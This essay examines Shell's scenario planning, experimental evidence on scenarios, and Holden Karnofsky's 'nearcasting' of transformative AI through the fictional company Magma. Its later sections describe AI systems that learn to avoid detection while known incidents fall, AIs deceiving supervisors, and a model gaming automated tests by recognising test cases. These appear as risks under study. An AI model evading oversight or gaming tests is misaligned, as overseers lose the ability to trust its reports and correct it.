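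New scenarios do not help much if each set starts from the last, as Shell's did in the 1990s. In 1992 the planners described "New Frontiers", in which markets opened and economies grew, and "Barricades", in which the world remained divided. They then came to see globalisation, free markets and new technology as forces to which "There Is No Alternative" (TINA). They built both of the 1995 scenarios on New Frontiers and asked only which way of embracing these forces would succeed best. One, "Just Do It!", favoured individual enterprise, and the other, "Da Wo", gave more weight to social cohesion and government. In 1998 they used Just Do It! as the basis for both new scenarios. Soon afterwards, world trade talks in Seattle collapsed amid violent protests against globalisation, which Cornelius and colleagues say was difficult to reconcile with TINA.

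A set of scenarios can lose much of its range this way. Suppose, for illustration, that New Frontiers had a 60% chance of being roughly right in 1992, and that if it was, Just Do It! had a 60% chance in 1995. The 1998 scenarios then covered futures with a combined chance of only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Managers still received two scenarios each time, so they may not have noticed that the range had narrowed. By the late 1990s, all the scenarios in a set took the same picture of the world economy for granted, which is close to having an official future. In 2001 the planners did ask whether TINA had been overturned, and gave a qualified no.

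People who challenge one official future can become attached to another, and Jefferson's account suggests that this happened to Wack and Newland. He calls them "incorrigible optimists" who took Belle Epoque seriously when most of their colleagues did not. In March 1976 Jefferson had what he admits was just a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him, and only one member of the team agreed. A scenario book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, a few months before the revolution that caused the second oil shock. Jefferson is telling a story in which he was right, so his account of his colleagues may not be fair.

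Expectations in the oil market changed in a similar way. Before 1973, few people in the industry had planned for expensive oil. By the early 1980s, according to Kleiner, oil traders assumed that the price would keep rising. Expensive oil, which Shell's planners had struggled to make believable, had become the normal expectation, and planners now had to challenge it.

### Shell's recent scenarios

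Climate change has been a central subject of Shell's scenarios for more than a decade. The 2013 pair, "Mountains" and "Oceans", explored how politics might speed or slow the move away from fossil fuels. Jefferson reports that new technology has since spread at the faster end of the range in Shell's recent scenarios, while policy has moved at the slower end.

In 2018 Shell added "Sky", which describes how the world could meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Newland and Wack had declined to write about futures they wanted, but Sky starts from a desired outcome and is meant to show governments and companies what they would have to do to reach it. According to Shell's book, there is no margin for stalled technologies, delays, indecisive policy or countries going back on their commitments. The three-miracles scenario of 1972 also listed everything that had to go right, but its purpose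 was to cast doubt on the future it described.

The 2021 set had two exploratory scenarios, "Waves" and "Islands", and an updated "Sky 1.5". The 2025 set has the same structure. In "Surge", artificial intelligence drives strong economic growth, and in "Archipelagos", countries put their own security and interests first. "Horizon" works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050. Shell has returned to three scenarios, but the third starts from a goal, so managers have no obvious middle scenario to choose.

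These scenarios differ on whether countries cooperate, how fast economies grow and how quickly clean energy spreads. They differ less on whether oil and gas remain in use. In a 2016 study of a world with net-zero emissions, oil, gas and other hydrocarbons still supplied 20% to 25% of energy, with plants and carbon capture offsetting the emissions. All three 2025 scenarios also have oil and gas in use in 2050. They may well remain in use that long, but Shell has a particular reason to test that assumption because it sells both.

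Shell now says its scenarios are not predictions, and that some of them explore the results of choices the world already seems to be making. It also says they are not its strategy or business plan and do not necessarily reflect how the business thinks or behaves. This is a sensible warning to investors, but it means the published scenarios cannot show what Shell's official future is today. To find that out, one would have to look at the gas fields and chemical plants the company is paying for and ask what kind of world would make them profitable.

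## Tests of whether scenarios loosen fixed expectations

At Shell the embargo came before anyone could measure what the scenarios had done to managers' thinking. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they ask people for forecasts or decisions, give some of them scenarios, and compare the answers. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenario planning. But three decades later, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. The paper also cites a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned more, but strong companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning. Most of the remaining literature consists of success stories,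 which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls extremely weak evidence.

Advocates say that scenarios "change minds", which can mean at least three things:

- **A wider range of expectations.** A planner who expected oil demand to grow by 5% to 7% a year now allows for anything from 0% to 8%.
- **Better calibrated expectations.** The planner's stated confidence matches how often she is right. If she gives many ranges and says each has a 90% chance of containing the true value, about 90% of them do.
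- **Different decisions.** The company cancels the refinery, or builds it in stages.

A company can achieve any of these without the others. A planner who makes all her 90% ranges enormous will be badly calibrated, because they will contain the truth nearly every time instead of 90% of the time. A board can cancel a refinery because one scenario frightened it, without understanding the future any better.

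### Wider ranges and greater confidence

The best evidence that scenarios widen people's confidence ranges comes from Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students picked a strategic issue they knew something about and gave a best estimate of a related quantity, such as a profit margin or a market share, with a confidence range around it. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. Scenario planners would hope for this result, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the study had no control group, and the students might have widened their ranges without scenarios, either because they thought about the question for longer or because they guessed what the experimenter wanted.

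In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked 186 psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Some first read one scenario about how the quantity might change, some read two, and a control group read none. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than the control group, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. This casts doubt on scenario planners' frequent advice to use several scenarios to prevent overconfidence.

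Phadnis and colleagues treat these results as contradictory and suggest that the control group, or the MBA students' greater familiarity with their questions, may explain the difference. But the two experiments may not conflict, because the range people give for a quantity is different from how confident they feel. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty about the quantity, but that people were as confident after reading conflicting scenarios as after reading a single one. Someone who reads two stories about Chicago might widen her range for the murder rate and also feel surer of her forecast, because she now has reasons for it.

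If so, a planner can't tell whether an exercise has worked by asking participants how confident they feel, because their confidence may grow whether or not their view of the future has widened.

### Calibration

There is almost no direct evidence on whether scenarios make expectations better calibrated. The fifty-year forecasts from 1996 cannot be checked until the 2040s. Schoemaker's experiments tested how wide people's ranges were and how coherent their beliefs were, but not whether the ranges contained the truth.

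The indirect case is reasonable because most people's ranges are too narrow, so scenarios that widen them should usually improve them. But a planner can widen the range for the wrong quantity, as Shell would have done if it had widened only its forecast of demand.

Calibration also depends on feedback, which scenario planners rarely get. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, note that weather forecasters are very well calibrated, probably because they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Experts on politics and economics do much worse. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Wright and Goodwin cite, some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions and usually did no better than simple statistical models. When their forecasts failed, the experts tended to say that the event had almost happened, or that only the timing was off.

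Scenarios are not predictions, so hardly any outcome can show that a set of them was poor. Planners could partly fix this by asking managers, before and after an exercise, for probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year or two.

### Why a vivid scenario seems more likely

People who imagine a sequence of events tend to judge it more likely than the probabilities of the separate events allow. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. According to Wright and Goodwin, the effect occurs when each event in the sequence causes the next, as in a well-written scenario.

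Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that investors will lose interest in internet companies next year. If they do, she sees a 50% chance that her company will be unable to raise money, and if that happens, a 50% chance that it will close. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Adding detail makes a story less probable but also more convincing, because each step makes the next seem natural. After reading a three-page story about this sequence, she might put its chance at 20%.

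Schoemaker thought scenarios help by using some biases, including the conjunction fallacy (judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone), to counteract others, such as overconfidence. If directors put the chance of a supply crisis at 1% and a careful estimate would be 10%, a vivid story that moves them to 15% brings them closer to the truth. If they already believed 10%, the same story might move them to 25% and make their estimate worse. So the planner first needs to know in which direction the audience is wrong.

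Wright and Goodwin suggest that using several scenarios can reduce overconfidence in any single one, but vividness could also inflate the probabilities managers assign to all of them. If managers read four mutually exclusive scenarios and give each a 35% chance, their probabilities add up to 140%. They have become more open-minded about each future without having a usable view of how likely any of them is. The experiment with conflicting scenarios is another reason to doubt that using several scenarios is enough to solve the problem.

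A more serious danger for a company with an official future is that its managers write the scenarios themselves. They will tend to base them on what they already believe, and imagining those beliefs in detail makes them seem even more plausible. Frances O'Brien observed in 2004 that participants in scenario exercises regularly choose exchange rates, interest rates and national economic growth as their main uncertainties. In a 1989 study, managers of Scottish knitwear companies named almost only other Scottish companies as serious competitors, although Scotland made less than 5% of the world's knitwear. Writing four scenarios about competition within Scotland would probably have made them more convinced that their serious competitors were Scottish.

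Wright and Goodwin propose two ways to prevent this. One is to bring in outsiders who disagree with the managers. Scenario planners, following Wack, call these outsiders "remarkable people". The other is to work backwards from the organisation's objectives. Managers state the best and worst results they think possible, for instance a market share between 10% and 20% in five years. The planner then proposes a more extreme result, say 5%, and asks what could cause it. They continue until nobody can think of a plausible cause, and write down why.

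Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in a 1989 experiment that people identify more causes for a result when they suppose it has already happened. Shell's $16 exercise worked in much the same way. Wright and Goodwin did not test their full procedure, so it is only a sensible suggestion.

### Students and experts making decisions

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students on the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might approve a project with "a 70% chance of success" but reject it when told that it has "a 30% chance of failure". Students who used scenario planning showed less of this bias. Scenario planning also had a better effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools, but the students rated their own decisions,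 and people who have just completed a thorough exercise may well overrate the result.

Phadnis and colleagues ran the test closest to what companies do. They held three workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what freight infrastructure to build over the next 30 years. The participants were chief executives of haulage companies, transport managers at large firms, government planners and others the agencies had picked for their knowledge of the region. They knew the agencies would use their answers.

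A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, such as a road, a rail line or a port, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of occupations in each group. The experts read their scenario in advance, then watched a video about it at the workshop and discussed what it would mean for the region. They used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three they thought wasteful. Then they answered the original questions again. After lunch they saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes, and answered the questions once more.

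At a state transport department, the experts had changed 55% of their 343 judgements by the end of the day. At an ocean port, they had changed 69% of 285. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because the experts' changes of mind about particular investments roughly cancelled out.

These percentages overstate the scenarios' effect, because a "change" includes any move up or down the confidence scale. Someone who says "very likely" on Monday may say "likely" on Thursday for no particular reason. The port's figure may be higher because the port used a seven-point scale and the transport department a four-point one. Without a control group, nobody can say how many judgements would have changed anyway.

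The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the port's experts had worked with only their own scenario, 47% of changed judgements had become more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. So the scenario seems to have influenced which investments the experts preferred. The comparison is slightly circular, though, because the same experts had just voted on which investments were useful, and people like to be consistent.

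At the third workshop, held at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure and choose projects later.

| Option | Before the scenarios | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (specific projects, least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
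| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (funds only, most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is the strongest evidence that scenarios can change decisions in the way their advocates intend, but it has limits. The 351 answers came from only 27 people, yet the statistical tests treat them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, so experts who had spent a day hearing that the future is uncertain could have guessed which answers were expected. The experts also bore no responsibility for the outcome, and the researchers did not measure whether the preference lasted or what the agency eventually built.

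Even so, half of the answers favoured the least flexible option. That may have been sensible, because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that some projects may have been worth starting in any future.

After a single scenario, experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had held with the greatest confidence, compared with more than 70% of the rest. This gives little reason to think that confident experts resist scenarios more than others do, or that scenarios work worst on the beliefs in an official future that most need testing. Phadnis and colleagues note that the scale itself may explain the gap, and a rough calculation supports them. An expert who is already certain that the port should build a terminal can't become more favourable to it, so their judgement can move in only one direction. At the port, experts changed about 76% of their less certain judgements,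 with roughly half of all changes going each way. If one direction is blocked, about 38% remain, which is close to what the researchers found among the certain judgements.

### Beta Co and the whisky bottler

Experiments last a day or less and usually ask people about decisions that do not threaten their jobs. Failures inside companies give a better idea of why managers resist, but consultants seldom publish them. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) described a failure of their own at a large corporation they called Beta Co. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, by Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, later compared it with a success.

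Before the exercise, the consultants interviewed Beta Co's nine senior managers. The managers knew that new technology could destroy their main business, and one said the company would not exist in ten years if it did not change. But they thought diversifying was dangerous, because an experimental venture had gone badly and they considered themselves amateurs in other markets. One said the decision belonged to the board. Others saw "no real rush to adapt" because the existing product would sell for another ten or even twenty years. Another hoped competitors would drop out and leave Beta Co as the only supplier.

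The scenarios made these answers much less comforting. The managers concluded that several new technologies would eventually replace their product, and treated this as predetermined. They then looked for a new strategy, but none of their ideas worked in all the scenarios, so the company carried on as before.

To explain this, the researchers used a theory of decisions under stress by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who see serious risks in both staying put and changing search carefully for a better option if they believe one exists and that they have time to find it. If they see no better option, they protect themselves by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of what they already do. Beta Co's managers were doing all three before the exercise. On this account, the scenarios made matters worse by showing the threat more clearly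 without offering a way out.

The success was at CBC, a Glasgow company that bottled whisky for its parent group and for other brands. Its managers disagreed about how serious their risks were, but they firmly believed they could improve the business. At one workshop, an outsider challenged their view that flexibility was their great strength. The managers came to see that CBC was carrying other companies' risks, because it paid for large stocks of empty bottles and labels and rearranged production whenever a customer ordered at short notice. Eighteen months later, a director reported that CBC had changed from an independent bottler into the unit that managed the whole group's supply chain.

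Wright and colleagues conclude that consultants should interview managers beforehand to find out whether they can cope with what the scenarios may show. This is good advice, but it rests on two companies that differed in many other ways. CBC had an inefficient arrangement with its customers, while Beta Co faced the end of its main product. The researchers offer their explanation as a conjecture and admit that their reading of the interviews is subjective.

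Beta Co's managers may have made the right choice. A company with a dying product and no talent for anything else may do best to sell that product for as long as it can. If so, the exercise improved the managers' expectations, and they were right to keep their strategy. That result is a failure only if the purpose of scenarios is to change what companies do.

### Why the internet company ignored "Gruel"

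This explanation does not fit the internet service provider Kleiner describes, which would not take its "Gruel" scenario seriously. Beta Co's managers saw the threat but had no answer to it. The internet company could have prepared fairly easily, but its managers did not think about the threat long enough to feel they needed an answer.

In his strategy+business article, Kleiner partly blames himself. He had told his clients that the Gruel scenario was plausible, and he later thought he should have told them it was predetermined. Clients succeeded easily in three of the four scenarios, so a client who treated all four as equally likely would have put the chance of success at 75%. Kleiner could have listed what had to go right for investors to keep paying for his clients' losses, as Shell's planners did with their three miracles.

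But his remedy works only if the consultant is right. The dot-com boom went on for years after sceptics first called it a bubble, and a company that started hoarding cash too early might have lost customers to rivals that were still spending. A consultant who announces that a crash is predetermined gives his clients a new official future, which they ought to test as they would the old one.

Resistance can also come from one powerful person. In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, O'Keefe and Wright describe a company whose chief executive held to his strategy despite strong pressure to change it. More vivid scenarios or a longer list of options will do little in such a company unless somebody else has the authority to act on them.

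### From the workshop to the budget

Managers who accept a set of scenarios may still not know how to use them. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a city water utility whose planners wrote several scenarios of supply and demand and gave them to operational managers, but most of the managers could not see how to use them. Ten years later, few people were interested when somebody proposed another exercise. At an American transport company, senior managers had lively discussions about electric trucks but did not want to present their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer said that his colleagues were trained to argue from data, and that the scenarios "may come across as fiction".

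Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend connecting scenarios to how a company already makes decisions. They advise managers to commit fully to investments that make sense in every scenario and keep the others flexible. If a new factory would be a good investment in a boom but a bad one in a recession, the company can build it in stages or share the cost with a partner. They also advise companies to decide which outside signals to watch and who will review them. The American military's Defense Logistics Agency had 15 experts assess about 100 signals every quarter and pass the 20 to 30 most relevant on for debate. This helped the agency notice that companies were slower than expected to adopt radio tags for tracking goods, and it adjusted its plans.

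Watching for signals doesn't help if people interpret them to fit what they already expect. During the Japanese attack on 7 December 1941, a submarine captain returning to port heard muffled explosions on shore and told his lieutenant commander that somebody must be blasting the new road from Pearl Harbor to Honolulu.

The advice is plausible, but the two authors support it mainly with cases they know first-hand, without comparison companies. They also overstate one result when they write that scenarios led transport experts away from immediate large projects and towards flexible approaches. In Phadnis's own workshop, half of the answers still favoured the specific projects.

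Their most useful case is the chemical producer Alchemy, because someone followed up on it later. Around 2011, its managers tested their supply chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios and gave priority to initiatives that would succeed in several of them. By mid-2014, the initiatives that suited most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. The scenarios seem to have influenced what Alchemy funded over several years. No experiment has shown such a lasting influence. It is less clear that the scenarios improved the company's results, since initiatives that make sense in most futures may also be easiest for managers to agree on.

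## Nearcasting and its assumption of a world like today's

Shell's managers unknowingly assumed that the future would resemble the present. In nearcasting, analysts make a similar assumption deliberately and state it at the start. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, which made grants for AI safety among other causes, introduced the method in August 2022. He wanted to know which actions and grants would make transformative AI less dangerous. Few seemed clearly good, because an action that helps on one theory of how AI will develop can do harm on another. For example, helping a careful company build AI faster might keep a reckless rival from building it first, or it might start a race that both would otherwise have avoided.

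Karnofsky defined nearcasting as trying to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that the main events, such as its development, happen in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's. In one version, companies develop transformative AI soon, with methods like the ones they already use.

### The analogy with election nowcasts

The name "nearcasting" comes from nowcasting. The website FiveThirtyEight had a "Now-Cast" that estimated who would win an election if it were held that day. This is easier than forecasting the actual result, because the analyst can ignore everything that might change before the vote. For the same reason, a nowcast looks too certain when read as a forecast. A candidate who leads by five points four months before an election would very probably win a vote held that day, but a scandal or a recession could wipe out the lead before the real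 one.

Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI arriving today was too extreme, so he instead assumed a world that had changed only a little. He later compared the method to asking which way a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up.

One early reader thought the name was too strong, because nowcasters can check their estimates against election results and have built up a record of success, while nobody can check a nearcast this way. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis." The objection is fair. The suggested name is clumsy, but the "scenario planning" part is accurate, because a nearcast is closer to one of Shell's scenarios than to a poll-based estimate. It describes a sequence of events so that analysts can work out what somebody should do about it. Unlike Shell's planners, the analyst starts with a single scenario and leaves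 the alternatives for later.

### Reasons for starting from today's world

Karnofsky gave three reasons for nearcasting and called all of them speculative. The simplest is that a nearcast gives planners somewhere to start. Once they know what they would do in a world like today's, they can ask how the future is likely to differ and whether each difference would change their plans. For example, planners might conclude from a nearcast that the leading company should protect its model from thieves. They can then ask whether this would matter as much if ten companies had equally good models. It probably wouldn't, because a thief would gain less of an advantage from stealing any one of them.

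His second reason is that transformative AI arrives soonest in the worlds most like today's, and planning may also do the most good in those worlds. People would have little time to react, and most of the world would be surprised, so the few who had prepared could make an unusually large difference.

This argument holds even if an early arrival is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years and a 60% chance that it comes later. A safety programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in the early case, because hardly anyone else would have prepared, but by only half a point in the later case, because governments and companies would have had time to do similar work. The early case then contributes 0.5 points of expected benefit (0.1 × 5) and the later case 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), even though the early case is only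 one-sixth as likely.

The programme could also do harm in the later case, which was the problem Karnofsky started with. If it raises the risk there by one point, the total is 0.5 − 0.6, so the programme slightly increases the overall risk. A planner who concentrates on early arrival therefore still has to check what the advice would do if transformative AI came late.

The remaining reason is that analysts can learn by asking every year or two what they would do if transformative AI were just around the corner, and seeing how their answers change as the world does. Karnofsky did not consider this a good feedback loop, but he valued it because work on AI strategy has so few. If nearcasts in 2022, 2024 and 2026 all recommend better security but only the first recommends a merger between companies, the security advice depends less than the merger advice on the circumstances of a particular year.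 The security advice could still be wrong, since the analysts may have made the same error each time.

### What can anyone say about a hypothetical future?

Karnofsky's main general reservation about nearcasting was that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He thought it would always be far less trustworthy than good work in the natural sciences, and he expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight.

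He still thought too few people were attempting it. In his view, the evidence that people cannot reason about the long-run future is weak, and earlier futurists rarely followed what now look like good forecasting practices, such as attaching probabilities to their predictions. This is only a partial answer, since Shell's January 1971 paper used probabilities and still did not allow for the rise in oil prices that followed.

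His better suggestion is that some features of the future are easier to predict than others. We can reasonably predict that average temperatures will rise over several decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He trusted predictions about what a technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will buy. Self-driving cars, for instance, need regulators' approval and have to compete with ordinary cars, so a forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about its use. A reader of a nearcast has to make the same distinction and decide which details could be wrong without undermining the advice.

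By July 2023 Karnofsky sounded more doubtful about the details. In *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said it was very hard to anticipate events even five years ahead in enough detail to help. He recalled that Open Philanthropy had funded biosecurity work for years before COVID-19, and that the work had helped less than it might have. He still tried to get ahead of AI because he thought it might move too fast for people to adapt as they went along.

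### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, applied the method to a fictional AI company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. His scenario had these conditions:

- **Transformative AI is close, and Magma knows it.** Its leaders have good reason to think they can build AI that automates scientific and technological progress within about a year.
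- **Magma trains its AI with human feedback on many kinds of task.** To simplify, people give the AI a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training adjusts it to earn more approval.
- **Magma can afford some delay.** It can release a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without expecting a competitor to release a similar but less safe one first.
- **Nobody can see much of what happens inside a model.** Developers may have better designs than in 2022, but the models still learn by trial and error.
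- **AI has not yet transformed the economy.** It has many commercial uses, but it cannot fully automate research or give anyone decisive power over everybody else, and economic growth is below 30% a year, roughly ten times the rate in 2022.

A footnote to *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, a later piece in the series, explains that the 6 to 24 months in the condition about delay is the period in which there is little chance that anyone else will release a comparable system, not the length of the whole story. Magma can try to extend this period. The company might have this time because it is well ahead, or because its closest competitors are about as careful as it is.

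The delay therefore depends on the nearest competitor who would not wait. Suppose a careful company is two months behind Magma and a careless one is nine months behind. Magma has nine months if the careful company also holds back, but only two if that company changes its mind, even though nobody's technology has improved.

Magma would use the time to make its AI safer, protect it from theft, and make deals with other companies, possibly including mergers, to reduce the pressure to race. The same analysis includes IAIA, an international agency that monitors AI projects and can act against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a body set up by treaty. Its main strength is that experts respect it and governments usually follow its recommendations. If milder measures failed, it might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including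 cyberattacks and credible military threats.

Karnofsky also assumed that Magma and IAIA do what is best for humanity and trust each other. He called this arrangement rosy and chose it to show what good strategies might look like. He acknowledged that IAIA was more speculative than Magma and unlike any existing organisation. The scenario therefore keeps technology and the economy close to those of 2022 but assumes considerably better institutions.

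Even with all these conditions fixed, two forecasters who worked through the scenario gave different estimates of Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI: 25% and 56%, each with a wide range. They also worried that people would take stories of this kind too seriously. A nearcast removes disagreements about when transformative AI will come and who will build it, but these forecasters still disagreed about how hard it would be to make the AI safe.

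### A nearly unchanged world implies a sudden transition

Karnofsky's most important reservation was about the scenario's premise that transformative AI is a year away and the world has hardly changed. Nearly all the change would then have to happen very quickly. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30% doubles in less than three. In the scenario, the economy could still be growing at its usual rate when Magma is about a year from building AI that could raise growth to 30%.

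He thought this was a key way reality was likely to differ from his story. He expected the transition to be much faster than most people imagined, but not quite as fast as in the story. If it is slower, AI will already have changed companies, governments and research before anyone builds a transformative system, and the world at that point will not be much like today's. For example, a reader commenting under *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* argued that the longer this intermediate period lasts, the more chance people have to use weaker AI to gain power over society, and that they might then interfere with the companies trying to build safe AI.

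Karnofsky kept the scenario partly because it was easy to picture. It involves a few large decisions, such as whether to release one very powerful system. In a gradual transition, a company might decide for the twentieth time in a year whether to ship a system slightly more capable and dangerous than the last. He thought it made sense to analyse the large decisions first and then apply the lessons to the small ones.

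Some lessons from the sudden scenario may not carry over to a gradual one. Magma can put all its delay into one release, but a company with twenty releases a year has no obvious moment to stop. If it added a month of safety work to each release, in sequence, a year's programme would take almost three years. If it delayed only the most dangerous release, it would have to recognise which one that was. Delay is a much clearer policy in the sudden scenario, so the simplification affects the advice as well as the story.

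He planned a later piece on how reality might diverge from the scenario, and he has at least varied the assumption he doubted most. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he mentions two "success stories" he had written about avoiding disaster, one with a relatively gradual transition and one with a more sudden one. He also says there that AI of roughly human ability could be followed within months by far more capable AI, although he expected even a few months to be enough for the roughly human-level AI to do a lot of useful work.

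Karnofsky also dropped the assumption that everyone important behaves well. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) tells stories in which people fail to prevent a disaster. In the main one, companies keep training their AIs not to misbehave, and the number of known incidents falls. Managers take this as proof of safety, but the AIs have mostly become better at avoiding detection. In *Success without dignity*, he argues that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

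By June 2023 he preferred the word "playbook" to "plan". *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* recommends alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), safety standards with monitoring, AI companies that are both careful and commercially successful, and better information security. He chose these because each could help somewhat even if the others went badly. This makes the advice less dependent on the Magma scenario, since better security is useful whether or not a trusted agency exists. However, the playbook still refers readers to the 2022 analysis for its two main phases, which are building safe AI of roughly human ability and then stopping others from deploying dangerous AI.

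### Comparing the conditions with 2026

Four years is long enough to see which conditions have lasted. The table gives a rough judgement of each and lists the agency's role separately.

| Condition in the 2022 scenario | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI is about a year away, and its developer knows it | Cannot be judged yet |
| One company can delay by 6 to 24 months | Doubtful |
| Training relies mainly on human feedback | No longer holds |
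| Models still learn by trial and error | Holds |
| Models remain opaque inside | Mostly holds |
| AI has not fully automated research | Holds, but perhaps not for long |
| Economic growth is below 30% a year | Holds easily |
| A trusted agency monitors AI projects | Was not true in 2022 and had not come true by early 2026 |

Nobody can judge the condition that transformative AI is near except in hindsight. A company may believe that transformative AI is a year away and be wrong by ten years. The growth condition holds, since the world economy is still growing at around 3% a year, but it is a weak test because an economy growing at 15% would also satisfy it despite being very unlike today's.

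### Could a leading company wait?

The possibility of delay matters most, because Magma does nearly all its safety work in the time it gains. Karnofsky has also said more about this condition since then than about the others. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. That July, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many developers did not want to slow down. Some did not believe in the risks, and others might accept them. He thought Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting people who wanted to work at the frontier.

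In February 2026, Karnofsky went further in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains a change he had pushed for in Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous AI. Earlier versions had given many people the impression that the company would pause on its own if it could not keep the risks low, and the new version moved away from this. He wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity.

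If he is right, neither of Magma's ways of gaining time is likely to work. A leader without a long lead needs its close competitors to be careful, and at least some of them are not. A pause of a few weeks would not be enough, because the scenario requires at least six months in which nobody less careful catches up.

Karnofsky's opinion is open to question. His wife cofounded Anthropic and is its president, and the family has a large financial interest in its success. People at a leading company have an obvious motive to believe that slowing down would achieve nothing. He also does not name the competitors he describes, so outsiders cannot check his description.

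Public rankings of AI models don't settle the question either. Karnofsky notes that even Anthropic finds it hard to know what its competitors' models can do, particularly the ones they use only internally. Suppose two companies take turns releasing the best public model every three months. Neither would seem to have a lead of more than three months, but one of them might have been using a much better model privately for most of a year. The delay condition concerns what competitors could deploy if the leader waited, and public rankings show only part of that.

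The reason for the short lead also matters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, says that Anthropic justified the new policy mainly as a response to a collective action problem. The company argued that if it alone slowed down to add protections, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Karnofsky rejects the view that the race is a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If it were one, Magma's deals with its competitors could give them all more time. But if some competitors want to race whatever the others do, they have no reason to accept such a deal, and only a government could restrain them.

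Even the full 24 months might not be enough for everything Magma has to do. Anthropic's previous policy would have required protecting more capable models against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this within two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so tightly that the effect would be similar.

Magma's leaders would also have to convince others that waiting was necessary. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that one type of risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between these positions a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. He fears that a company that paused there would look alarmist and help its competitors. This problem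 barely comes up in the 2022 scenario because Magma and IAIA are trustworthy and trust each other.

### Training, opacity and research

Developers have changed their training methods since Karnofsky wrote *Success without dignity*, partly as he expected. At the time, the most capable models had gone through a great deal of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. He thought this was relatively good for safety, because such a model would pick up many human concepts and have few opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that developers would come to rely more on rewarding outcomes and that this would be worse for safety.

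Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. 80,000 Hours was asking Karnofsky by July 2025 whether reinforcement learning would make everything worse. The models still learn by trial and error, so the general condition holds, but a person giving a thumbs up or down no longer describes the process well.

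This affects Magma's safety measures. In the 2022 scenario, the main worry is that an AI learns to please or mislead the people who judge it. An AI rewarded through automatic tests can also learn to exploit the tests, such as by writing a program that recognises the test cases and fails on everything else. Better human judgement would not prevent this unless someone examined the program as well as its score.

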